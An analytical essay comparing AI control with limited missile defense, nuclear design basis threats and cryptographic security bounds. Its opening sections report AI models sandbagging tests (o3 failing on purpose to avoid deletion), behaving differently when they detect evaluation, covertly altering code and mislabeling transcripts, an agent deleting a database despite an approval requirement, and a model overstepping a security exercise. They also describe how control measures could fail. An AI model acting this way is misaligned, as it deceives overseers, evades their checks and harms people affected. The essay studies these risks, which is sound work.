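# AI control as defense against a bounded threat, compared with limited missile defense

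## The problem of using an AI system that may be working against its developer

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to make an AI system safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has since recommended a federal program to develop control systems. Limited missile defense is an older, similar idea. A country builds interceptors to stop a small missile attack, knowing that a large one would get through. In both fields, engineers decide how strong an attacker to plan for and build the defense to match. This limit may be sound engineering, or it may give false reassurance because the defense fails once the attacker becomes stronger than planned.

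### Why good behavior settles so little

A developer trains a large AI model by adjusting it until its outputs look right. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, and experts can only partly work them out after training. The developer therefore judges the model mostly by what it does, and tests it on a wide range of inputs before giving it real work. CSET compares this testing to an employee background check, which is useful for screening but doesn't guarantee later conduct.

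The screen is weakest against a model that is scheming, which means hiding its aims from overseers while working toward goals they would reject. Unlike an ordinary machine fault, a scheming model might try to evade inspection. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that such models could be very hard to handle because they would conceal their misalignment and sabotage experiments meant to detect it. In a talk titled *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, described two ways a scheming model might deceive its developer. It might turn down a fake opportunity to do harm, in the hope that the developer will later deploy it where it has real ones. It might also feign incompetence so that the developer underestimates what it can do.

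CSET describes two ways a model could acquire hidden goals. The goals can emerge in training, where an attempt to discourage dangerous behavior may instead teach the model to conceal it. An outsider can also tamper with the training data so that the model behaves dangerously only under certain conditions. Researchers have demonstrated both in the laboratory.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is not scheming if a scheming model could recognize the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of scheming at 5 percent and runs a test that would expose a scheming model half the time. If the model passes, the estimate falls to about 2.6 percent. Passing ten such tests would lower it to about one in 20,000 if the tests were independent. But they are not, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. If a scheming model would recognize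 and pass every test, the estimate should stay at 5 percent no matter how many tests the model passes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for signs of this awareness in its models' internal states. It found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected these figures and objected that they leave out the most useful fact, which is how far the awareness changed the model's behavior and in which direction. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of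 either.

A small experiment gives one such estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when told in the prompt that the environment was a benchmark. Telling its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same thing made almost no difference (57 percent and 53 percent). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The feigned incompetence that Shlegeris described also has a precedent. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model read that high scorers would face deletion, worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

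None of these results shows a model carrying out a long-term plan. Taking a shortcut on a task falls far short of scheming, and the o3 result came from a situation that researchers had built to provoke it. The same is true of the 2026 simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Broader reviews are cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities but finds too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for strategic deception as emerging and the evidence for situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, as highly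 contested. Its overall verdict is weak plausibility, which it explicitly attributes to the immaturity of the tests rather than to a finding that the risk is low.

Control researchers call a model untrusted if it is capable enough that its developer cannot rule out that it is scheming. The term describes what the developer knows about the model, so a model with good intentions can still be untrusted. On present evidence, many untrusted models may have good intentions.

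### Using the model anyway

Developers use untrusted models, rather than leaving them switched off, because these models are also their most useful ones. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, and that in 2026 this use extends across whole organizations. It includes building the next models and automating safety evaluations. An AI company may have thousands of AI agents (models that take actions on their own) writing code and running experiments around the clock, and CSET points out that human employees cannot check everything the agents propose.

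A scheming model in that position could do considerable harm. CSET's examples include an agent that uses the company's computers for unauthorized experiments and an agent that covertly influences the training of later models so that they share its goals. An agent can also do harm without scheming. One deleted a software company's live database after being explicitly told to wait for human approval.

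An incident in 2026 shows that a developer's view of a model can change after the model is finished. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this on August 4. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, dated September 1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and cited its increased uncertainty after such disclosures. Its investigation of what the behavior revealed, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting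 incident* (2026), appeared on October 23. For just over seven weeks, the company was working with a revised estimate of the risk but had not published an explanation of the behavior that prompted the revision.

### Alignment and control

Developers can make an untrusted model less dangerous through alignment, which shapes the model's goals so that it does not try to cause harm, or through control, which restricts its surroundings so that it could not cause harm even if it tried. Redwood Research's *AI Control* calls an AI controlled if it is unable to cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. The two approaches are complementary, and CSET describes control as a second line of defense behind alignment.

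A product of two probabilities expresses the relation:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model is scheming) × P(catastrophe, given that it is scheming)

Work on alignment lowers the chance that a model schemes, and work on control lowers the chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. Using invented numbers again, if the first chance is 5 percent and the second is 10 percent, the overall risk is 0.5 percent. Control is attractive to a developer who cannot read a model's intentions because the developer can work on the second chance without knowing the first. But if the model becomes able to defeat the safeguards every time, the overall risk rises to the full 5 percent.

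Developers estimate the second factor with a red team, a group of people or models that play the adversary to test a defense. The red team tries to cause harm under the restrictions the real model would face, and the developer measures how often it succeeds. Redwood argues that developers should measure a model's capability to subvert the safeguards and can leave open its propensity to do so.

Proponents of AI control evaluate safeguards by assuming that the model is hostile and that its ability is limited. If the safeguards hold against the best attack a model of that ability could mount, they should also hold against the real model, whatever its intentions, as long as its ability is no greater.

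In practice, developers rely on both alignment and control, but not equally. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". It also claims that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore more confident in its models' alignment than in its control measures.

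That confidence also depends on another claim in the case, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave unseen. Covert underperformance is inherently hard to detect, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic counts the absence of evidence for certain kinds of misalignment as evidence of low risk because it assumes that models are unlikely to misbehave in secret. Anthropic reasoned similarly about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, writing that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about its goals. Anthropic also acknowledges, as limitations of its August case, that covert capabilities may be stronger and awareness of tests more common than it believes. The developer therefore relies on a limit to the model's abilities both to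 trust its tests of the model's intentions and to trust its safeguards.

People who favor control do not expect any such limit to hold forever. CSET warns that control in its present form might falter against agents with highly advanced skills in hacking and strategy, and that it may be hard to tell when this happens, partly because today's evaluations rely on red teams of human-level ability. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring against the risk of a system "deliberately undermining human control", but did not expect this to remain sufficient if models grew much stronger at the relevant reasoning. Redwood sees the same trend as a reason for control, because as models get better at recognizing tests and at strategic reasoning, it will be harder to verify that they are trustworthy and so more important to bound the damage if they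 are not. Both points seem right, so the progress that makes control more necessary also brings models closer to the ability at which it stops working.

### The comparison with missile defense

The United States gradually narrowed its missile defense from an unlimited aim to a limited one. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, hoping to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which would have meant stopping a full Soviet attack. A month later, a presidential commission found that current technology offered no real promise of defending the country against a massive nuclear attack in that century (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2013, a blog on nuclear policy). According to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from a Washington think tank, the mission shrank to stopping 10 to 200 reentry vehicles (the parts of a missile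 that carry the warheads back into the atmosphere) under George H. W. Bush, then 5 to 20 missiles under Bill Clinton, and after that an unspecified number from North Korea and Iran.

Control researchers usually draw other parallels. CSET writes about untrustworthy employees, and Shlegeris, in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), writes about insider threats and human espionage. Nobody in the field appears to have compared AI control with missile defense, but three shared features support the comparison. First, the adversary can think, so unlike wind or an earthquake, it can study the defense and change its attack. Second, the defender states a limit on the attack it means to stop. Third, the defender can't rehearse with the real attacker, so it tests against a stand-in, which is a target missile in missile defense and a red team in AI control.

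The comparison with employees fits better in one respect, since a model, like an employee, works inside the organization it might harm. But an employee's abilities change little from year to year, so a security department can plan around them. The abilities of AI models grow, as arsenals do, so missile defense is the better guide to what happens to a stated limit over time. Neither comparison reflects the fact that an AI developer builds its potential adversary itself and decides when to build a stronger one, whereas a government has little say in the size of a rival's arsenal.

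Neither AI control nor limited missile defense is meant to stop every attacker, so it would be unsurprising if a strong enough one got through. It is harder to say what a defender gains if tests show that a defense works only against attackers below some level of ability, and how long that gain lasts.

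## What it means to design against a bounded adversary

A defense that works only against attackers below some level of ability comes with a conditional guarantee. Let C be the adversary class, the set of all adversaries that lie within the threat bound. The guarantee is then:

P(harm, given adversary a) ≤ e, for every a in C

The chance of harm is at most e, whichever member of the class C attacks and whatever tactics it chooses. To make this claim specific, the defender has to decide who belongs to C, what counts as harm and how large e may be. The defender also has to state the period or number of attempts that e covers, because a 1 percent chance of harm per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance over 100 independent attempts.

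The guarantee gives no figure for adversaries outside C, who might succeed slightly more often than e or every time. Nor does it establish that the real adversary is inside C, which is a separate factual claim and needs its own evidence. If q is the chance that the real adversary lies outside the class, and outsiders always succeed, the overall chance of harm has this upper limit:

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) × e + q

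In AI control, e limits the chance of catastrophe given that a model is scheming, and q is the chance that the model is more capable than its developer believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that e is 1 percent and q is 10 percent. The limit on the overall risk is then 10.9 percent. Halving e by improving the safeguards lowers that limit only to 10.45 percent, while halving q lowers it to 5.95 percent. Once a defense works well against the class of threats it was designed for, most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about whether the threat falls within that class.

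For a full worst-case guarantee, C would have to include every possible adversary. A few such guarantees exist. When a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher that combines it with a random key of the same length, an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can learn only the message's length. But the sender and receiver must share in advance a secret key as long as all the text they will ever send, and they can never reuse any part of it. No guard force or missile interceptor has a comparable guarantee, however much is spent on it.

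A bounded guarantee is a stronger claim than an average over likely attackers because it must hold for every attacker in a class. Suppose a lock stops 99 burglars out of 100, but the last one has a special tool and always gets in. If each is equally likely to turn up, the average chance of a break-in is 1 percent, and an insurer could price a policy on that figure. A bounded guarantee of 1 percent would be false for any class that includes the burglar with the tool. The average also becomes wrong if the other burglars hear about the tool and buy one. A bounded guarantee already covers every choice a member of the class could make, so a change of tactics doesn't invalidate it unless the attacker also gains an ability that the class excludes.

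### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have worked with an adversary class of this kind for about half a century. They call it the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a site must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, defines it in *Design-basis threat (DBT)* by the adversary's type, composition and capabilities. Its commissioners have clarified that guards must stop the attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radiation, but need not defeat them in a military sense.

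The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* advises governments on how to write such a description. Intelligence services, police, the military and the regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. Officials then exclude attackers who could not cause unacceptable harm and, more cautiously, those who have no motive to. They record the reason for each exclusion so that they can reverse the decision if new information arrives. They may not exclude an attacker on the ground that the existing guards would win, since an operator could later dismiss guards that the design basis threat no longer justified.

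Next, officials combine what remains into a few types of adversary. Each type has to be a realistic combination of traits, so they can't just add together the worst features of every group. Then they adjust the types for policy. They usually raise the assumed abilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence or for how attackers might develop, and they may lower them after weighing costs against benefits. Finally, the authority the state has put in charge tailors the result to particular sites, hears from operators, and makes the final decision.

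A design basis threat is therefore partly an estimate and partly a decision. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), an earlier edition of the guidance, explains that a design basis threat draws on credible intelligence but is "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats". A plant can fully satisfy its regulator even if no one has shown that the next attacker will fit the description.

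The IAEA asks each government to choose a level of attacker ability above which the state, rather than the operator, is primarily responsible for defense. The operator may still help to resist a stronger attack or limit the damage, but protection above the bound depends on whether the state is ready.

### How the United States raised its bound

In 1967, American regulators ruled that nuclear plants need not protect themselves against an "enemy of the United States", leaving that defense to the government. NRC officials trace the provision to fears of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The first American design basis threat came only in the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to it after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993.

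After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered a larger increase. Its order of April 29, 2003 specified more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC described the new level as the largest reasonable threat that a private guard force should have to meet. Congress then told the NRC to consider 12 further factors, and NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) put the stronger requirements into general regulations. The 2007 rule, which took effect that April, covered attackers who might form several teams, enter from several directions, arrive by boat and time a vehicle bomb to coincide with another assault. In January 2009 the staff proposed further additions, which failed on a 2–2 vote while one commissioner's seat was vacant.

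GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, judged the process behind the 2003 revision generally logical, but found that some changes did not follow from the analysis of terrorists. The NRC's threat analysts had sent a draft to the nuclear industry, whose trade association objected to the vehicle bomb and several weapons. The association estimated that defending against one weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped some of the weapons.

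The commissioners removed two more weapons that their analysts thought attackers could plausibly use. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The Department of Energy, which protects comparable sites of its own, planned for several weapons that the NRC left out. NRC officials told GAO that the changes resulted from further study of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO did not find otherwise, but it concluded that the process created an appearance of industry influence. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably handle. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

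A regulator can legitimately decide that a plant should not have to pay for defense against some weapon. If it says openly that attackers may carry the weapon, the government knows it has a gap to fill. Lowering the estimate of what attackers carry would instead hide the gap, and nobody would have to fill it. GAO therefore recommended that the NRC keep its threat analysts apart from the officials who consult the industry. The NRC said it planned to separate the two tasks.

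A weak attacker can still fall outside a bound. A few hijackers with knives and an airliner are beyond the American design basis threat, while a better-armed squad on foot may be within it. In 2007 the NRC rejected a proposal to surround plants with steel beams and cables. It said that plants already had to limit the effects of large fires and explosions, and that the military and other federal bodies would deal with attacks from the air. Two years later it required new reactors to withstand an airliner crash, but exempted existing ones.

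### Objections to the design basis threat

Kuperman and Kirkham (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, made two of the main criticisms of this approach. They argued that it ignores how attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and that governments set the bound well below the strongest credible threat because they cannot afford more. They estimated that the NRC assumed five or six outside attackers, compared with about 20 assumed by the Department of Energy and the 19 hijackers on September 11.

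The problem of adaptation also affects the evidence behind the bound. In *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, Bunn, Roth and Tobey pointed out that past attackers may have brought only as many people as they thought they needed, and would bring more against a stronger defense if they could do so without detection. Bunn and colleagues also warned against relying on a country's own history. In 2009, a gang scattered spikes on the roads, left a fake bomb at the police heliport, landed a helicopter on the roof of a Swedish cash depot and blew open the vault. Sweden was not known for such threats, and many of the gang had come from Serbia. Scott (2018), in *Design Basis Threat*, pointed out that the method depends on a state's ability to predict threats, and that predicting them is becoming harder as they broaden.

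The objection about adaptation is partly too strong. The IAEA expects operators to prepare for every credible combination of the abilities in the design basis threat, including an insider working with outsiders and a cyberattack that supports a physical one. A sound defense therefore holds whichever combination of these abilities an attacker chooses. It is harder to defend against an attacker who learns where the bound lies and acquires enough capability to exceed it, which is partly why governments keep the details of the threat secret.

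Kuperman and Kirkham considered using game theory instead of a bound. A defender would spread its spending so that every target offered an attacker the same expected payoff, given the chance of success, the consequences and how much the attacker valued them. They found this impractical because defenders can't know what attackers value and no single body controls the defenses of every possible target. It would also leave a site open to attackers who could strike it but seemed uninterested. They concluded that this approach might be less efficient than a design basis threat. With a bound on ability, defenders don't have to guess at motives, and the same is true in AI control.

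Bunn and colleagues likewise kept the design basis threat and proposed a common international minimum as "a floor, not a ceiling". Their proposal only partly addresses the complaint about cost. It would stop a government from choosing a very low bound to save money, but a government facing stronger attackers would still have to decide how far above the minimum to go.

Regulators can also change a bounded guarantee without changing the class of adversaries it covers. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to keep the design basis threat but change many of the requirements built around it. Plants could aim to prevent radiation releases above set doses, instead of the current aim of preventing significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The required confidence would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", terms that the commissioners had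 treated as equivalent since 2016. The proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and allow plants to rely partly, or with special approval wholly, on police and other outside forces. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that, under a separate decision, plants will lead their own mock attacks by 2028.

NRC (2026) defended the proposal as replacing outdated rules with a focus on credible risks, with no loss of security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disagreed in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Its nuclear safety director argued that the proposal was meant to save owners money and would accept releases worse than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He added that police might arrive late and lack the training. In the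 formula, C would stay the same, but the definition of harm and the stated standard for e would change. An unchanged design basis threat therefore cannot by itself show that plants are as safe as before.

### An adversary with limited computing time

Cryptographers can define their class of adversaries numerically. Under a typical definition, a cipher is secure if every adversary that computes for at most t steps has at most a chance e of breaking it. The class contains every possible program that finishes within t steps, including programs nobody has thought of. In this respect it is much wider than a design basis threat, which covers listed weapons and tactics.

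The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried 10^18 keys a second, roughly what the largest supercomputers could manage if each arithmetic operation tested a whole key, would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. After a century, the attacker would have had about a one in 100 billion chance of finding the key.

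These figures assume that no attack is much faster than trying every key. The main reason to trust that assumption for everyday ciphers is that experts have spent decades looking for faster attacks and publishing what they found. A bound on computing time can therefore fail if the attacker gets either a faster machine or a better method.

Quantum computers would bring both, but their effect would vary greatly between ciphers. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds one key among N in about √N steps, so it needs about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key. That would take 18 seconds at 10^18 steps a second, but quantum computers will probably be far slower. At a million steps a second, it would take almost 600,000 years. The defender can also switch to a 256-bit key, which brings the attacker's work back up to 2^128 steps and, for the standard cipher AES, requires only about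 40 percent more computing.

RSA, which has protected much of the world's internet traffic and many of its digital signatures, has no such remedy. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers multiplied together to make a key. On ordinary computers, the work required by the best known method rises so steeply with the key's length that moderately longer keys keep attackers out. For a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, the work would rise only with about the cube of the length. Doubling the key's length would multiply both the attacker's work and the legitimate user's decryption work by about eight, so the defender would gain no relative advantage. In 2017, cryptographers who tried to design a version of RSA that could withstand quantum attacks arrived at keys of about a terabyte.

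A defense can fail gradually or completely when an adversary exceeds the bound. Grover's algorithm weakens a cipher by a known amount, and the defender can recover by using a longer key. Shor's algorithm leaves no practical version of RSA secure. The earlier example gave the real adversary a 10 percent chance of lying outside the class, and the limit on overall risk was 10.9 percent because adversaries outside the class always succeeded. If they succeeded only 20 percent of the time, the limit would be 2.9 percent. A defender who is unsure of the bound therefore has good reason to prefer a defense that fails gradually, even if it performs slightly worse within the class.

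### Replacing a bound before it fails

Governments have begun to replace RSA even though no publicly known quantum computer can break the keys in use. The US standards agency NIST invited proposals for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. In a draft timetable that November, NIST proposed discouraging RSA with 2048-bit keys, a common length, after 2030 and forbidding RSA entirely after 2035. The National Security Agency requires most new equipment for US national security systems to support the new methods from January 1, 2027. Britain's cyber security agency has asked organizations to move their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

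The timetable spans almost two decades from the first call for proposals, and the threat has grown during that time. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits, the basic units of such a machine. By 2025, a new estimate was below one million. The drop came from better methods, so RSA would have lost much of its safety margin even if nobody had built a larger machine.

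For some data the replacement may already be too late, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a suitable machine exists. By the mathematician Michele Mosca's rule, a secret is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years the defender needs to change systems, exceed the years until the machine arrives. For example, records that must stay private for 15 years are at risk if the change takes eight years and the machine arrives in 20.

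The new bounds may also be wrong. In 2022, two researchers found a mathematical shortcut that broke one version of SIKE, a method that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had been under public study for over a decade. NIST had chosen other methods for its first standards, based on several different mathematical problems, so SIKE's failure did not compromise them.

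### Four tests of a bound

Nuclear security and cryptography suggest four tests for a threat bound: whether the defender has stated it, measured the adversary against it, left a margin, and planned for when the adversary exceeds it.

Stating a bound precisely lets someone describe an adversary just outside it. Cryptographers publish their bounds, so anyone can look for an attack that needs fewer steps. The NRC publishes only a general description of its design basis threat and withholds the number of attackers and their exact weapons. This denies attackers useful information, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the bound is adequate. GAO had to restrict some of its findings to a classified version of its report.

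Nuclear security is weakest at measuring the adversary. A cryptographer can judge a cipher by how much computation the best published attack requires. The NRC's analysts had little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants, so in 2003 they based their assumed number of attackers on the size of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to be detected, and that several cells would not necessarily attack one plant together. Intelligence officials had no information to contradict this estimate, but they stressed to GAO how uncertain it was. AI developers can at least test the potential adversary directly, and they compare its abilities with capability thresholds, the levels at which their rules require stronger safeguards.

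A margin is large enough only if it lasts until the defender can build something stronger. American plants had about 18 months to make the changes that followed the April 2003 order. The IAEA suggests that states consider designing new facilities to withstand stronger attackers than those in the current assessment, because later upgrades may cost more. A margin that lasts several years for a power plant may last only a few months for an AI developer if the developer's next model is much more capable.

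The plan has to name who will act and what they will do. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an attack anywhere changes the assessment. It also recommends preparing extra security measures in advance for each raised level of alert, so that operators can respond before officials finish rewriting the design basis threat. But even a planned response can be too slow. Kuperman and Kirkham estimated that a police assault team would need an hour and a half to reach an American nuclear plant, while attackers could set off a meltdown within minutes. They proposed a second, larger design basis threat that government forces would have to be able to defeat.

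## How missile defense narrowed the threat it plans for

American missile defense planners have changed their threat bound about six times since 1983, usually by lowering it. Planners can lower a bound because the threat has shrunk, or because they can't build or afford a defense against the original threat. In the second case, the stronger attacker still exists, but planners have stopped preparing for it.

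The table gives the main plans, with figures from CSIS for every row but the last. A countermeasure is anything an attacker adds or changes to defeat a defense, such as a decoy.

| Plan | Planned-for attack | Planned interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative, Phase 1 (1987) | 40 percent of the first wave of Soviet missiles | 1,000 on the ground, at least as many in space |
| Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (1991) | 10 to 200 warheads from any source | 750 on the ground, 1,000 in space |
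| Clinton, first stage | 5 missiles without countermeasures | 20 |
| Clinton, expanded first stage | 10 missiles with limited countermeasures | 100 |
| Clinton, third stage | Up to 20 missiles with more advanced countermeasures | 250 |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense (since 2004) | An undefined number from North Korea and Iran | 44 |
| Golden Dome order (2025) | Any missile attack by any adversary | Not published |

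### From a Soviet first strike to a stray submarine

Strategic Defense Initiative planners gave up on stopping every missile well before the Cold War ended. In July 1987 the Pentagon approved a first phase that allowed for a leakage (the share of attacks that get through a defense) of 60 percent. It was meant to deter a Soviet strike on American missile silos by making the outcome too uncertain. Planners left protecting the population to a third phase, which depended on lasers and other beam weapons that nobody had shown to be feasible. The Soviet arsenal wasn't shrinking, so this first reduction in the program's goal came from the limits of the technology.

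Cost had shaped an even earlier bound on the threat. In 1963 analysts working for Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, concluded that a missile defense would cost the United States more than the Soviets would have to spend on extra missiles to beat it. Congress pressed for a system anyway, and McNamara settled on a small one, Sentinel, to protect cities from China's much smaller arsenal or an accidental Soviet launch. The Soviet Union remained by far the greater danger, but the country could afford a defense against China.

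The 1991 plan more plausibly followed a change in the threat. Henry Cooper, who soon afterward ran the program, had proposed preparing for up to 200 warheads, about what a single rogue submarine might launch. President George H. W. Bush adopted the idea in January 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. At the height of the Cold War, each superpower had deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads, according to the American Physical Society's report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The plan was therefore designed for an attack about 2 percent the size of the old Soviet arsenal.

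The number of ground-based interceptors fell by only a quarter, even though the new plan defended against a far smaller class of adversaries. The new plan also tolerated a far smaller chance of harm. Phase 1 could let most of the missiles through, while the new plan was supposed to protect all 50 states. This stricter standard offset much of the reduction in interceptors that the smaller threat would have allowed.

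Some missile defense plans took their number of interceptors from a treaty, not from a count of enemy missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 interceptors each, at one site. In 1988 Senator Sam Nunn proposed a system of 100 interceptors, which might have stopped only one or two Soviet missiles with multiple warheads. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 also called for 100.

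### Five missiles, then twenty

The Clinton administration first cut the budget for homeland missile defense by more than half, to under $1 billion. A 1995 intelligence estimate supported the lower priority, predicting that for the next 15 years no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Congress rejected the estimate and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which reported in 1998 that it had understated the danger. Shortly afterward North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. A 1999 law then made it national policy to deploy a defense against "limited" attack as soon as the technology allowed.

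North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) until July 2017, so the rejected estimate was right on that point. The decision to prepare was not necessarily a mistake, because a national missile defense takes many years to build and a government that waited for the first test would have started too late. But the case shows how far a forecast alone can move the bound on the threat a defense is planned for.

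The Clinton plan is unusually informative because it gave numbers for both the attack and the defense. From the first stage to the third, the planned-for attack grew from 5 missiles to 20, while the number of interceptors grew from 20 to 250. Planners were therefore allowing 4 interceptors for each simple missile and 12.5 for each missile with better countermeasures. The second stage kept the attack at 10 missiles and the interceptors at 100, but added radars and upgrades to cope with better countermeasures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense* reports that in 2000 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which costs policies for Congress, estimated that this step would cost $6 billion. The whole plan would have cost nearly $49 billion through 2015.

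A bound based only on the number of missiles therefore leaves out much of what makes an attack hard to stop. A bound on an AI model would have the same problem if it covered the number of times the model tries to cause harm but not its skill at disguising those attempts.

### A system with no stated number

President Clinton left the decision to deploy to his successor. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and ordered an initial system to be ready by 2004. That system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is still the only one that protects the American mainland from ICBMs. Its planners did not publish how many missiles it had to stop. General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, said he did not want to change the program's baseline whenever the threat changed, because each change could delay the program and raise its cost. He preferred to plan for a wide range of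 abilities that an adversary might acquire over time.

Kadish had a practical point, since a design that changes with every intelligence report may never be finished. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell when the threat has outgrown the defense, which is also a problem with the unpublished details of the design basis threat.

The planned number of interceptors still kept changing, and two of the increases were clearly responses to the threat. Bush planned 44 in Alaska and California and 10 in Poland. President Obama canceled the Polish site and stopped at about 30, then restored the figure of 44 in March 2013, weeks after a North Korean nuclear test. The Biden administration planned 20 more from 2028, again because of North Korea.

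The system may not have kept up with North Korea's arsenal. According to the American Physical Society, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so 44 interceptors are enough for 8 to 11 objects. North Korea probably already has more than a dozen liquid-fueled ICBMs that can reach at least part of the continental United States. If all of them worked, they could use up the interceptors without any decoys. With 64 interceptors, the system could engage 12 to 16 objects.

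Officials have openly explained why the system leaves out Russia and China. In 2015 Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that defense against such threats was "too hard and too expensive and too strategically destabilizing to even try", according to CSIS. He did not cite any decrease in the danger from either country. The United States relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter attacks beyond the system's bound, much as a power plant relies on the state to handle attacks its guards are not expected to stop. AI control has no obvious equivalent to that deterrent.

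In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law describing the attacks the program must defend against, but the change did not make the interceptors in Alaska and California more capable.

### What it costs to add one more missile

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set three conditions for a missile defense. It must be effective, and it must be able to survive a direct attack, because a fragile defense tempts an enemy to strike it first. Expanding it must also cost the defender less than overcoming it costs the attacker, because otherwise the attacker will build more missiles.

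The third condition concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to offset each unit the attacker spends. Nitze wanted it below 1. Lengthening an AES key meets this standard easily.

Missile defense has a much worse cost ratio. A current ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million, so firing four at one warhead costs $280 million. North Korea does not publish what it pays for a missile, but the Pentagon's 2024 estimate for Sentinel, the new American ICBM, can serve as a stand-in that favors the defense. That estimate works out to about $210 million per missile, including silos and control centers. Against one missile with one warhead and no decoys, the defense would then spend about $1.30 for every $1 the attacker spends.

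If the missile also releases ten cheap balloons that the defender cannot tell from the warhead, the defender has to hit 11 objects. At four interceptors per object, that takes 44, the entire American stock. They cost $3.1 billion, so the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is almost 15 to 1. If a North Korean missile costs less than an American one, the ratio is higher. The next type of interceptor will cost more than $500 million, though each will carry several kill vehicles, the parts that collide with targets.

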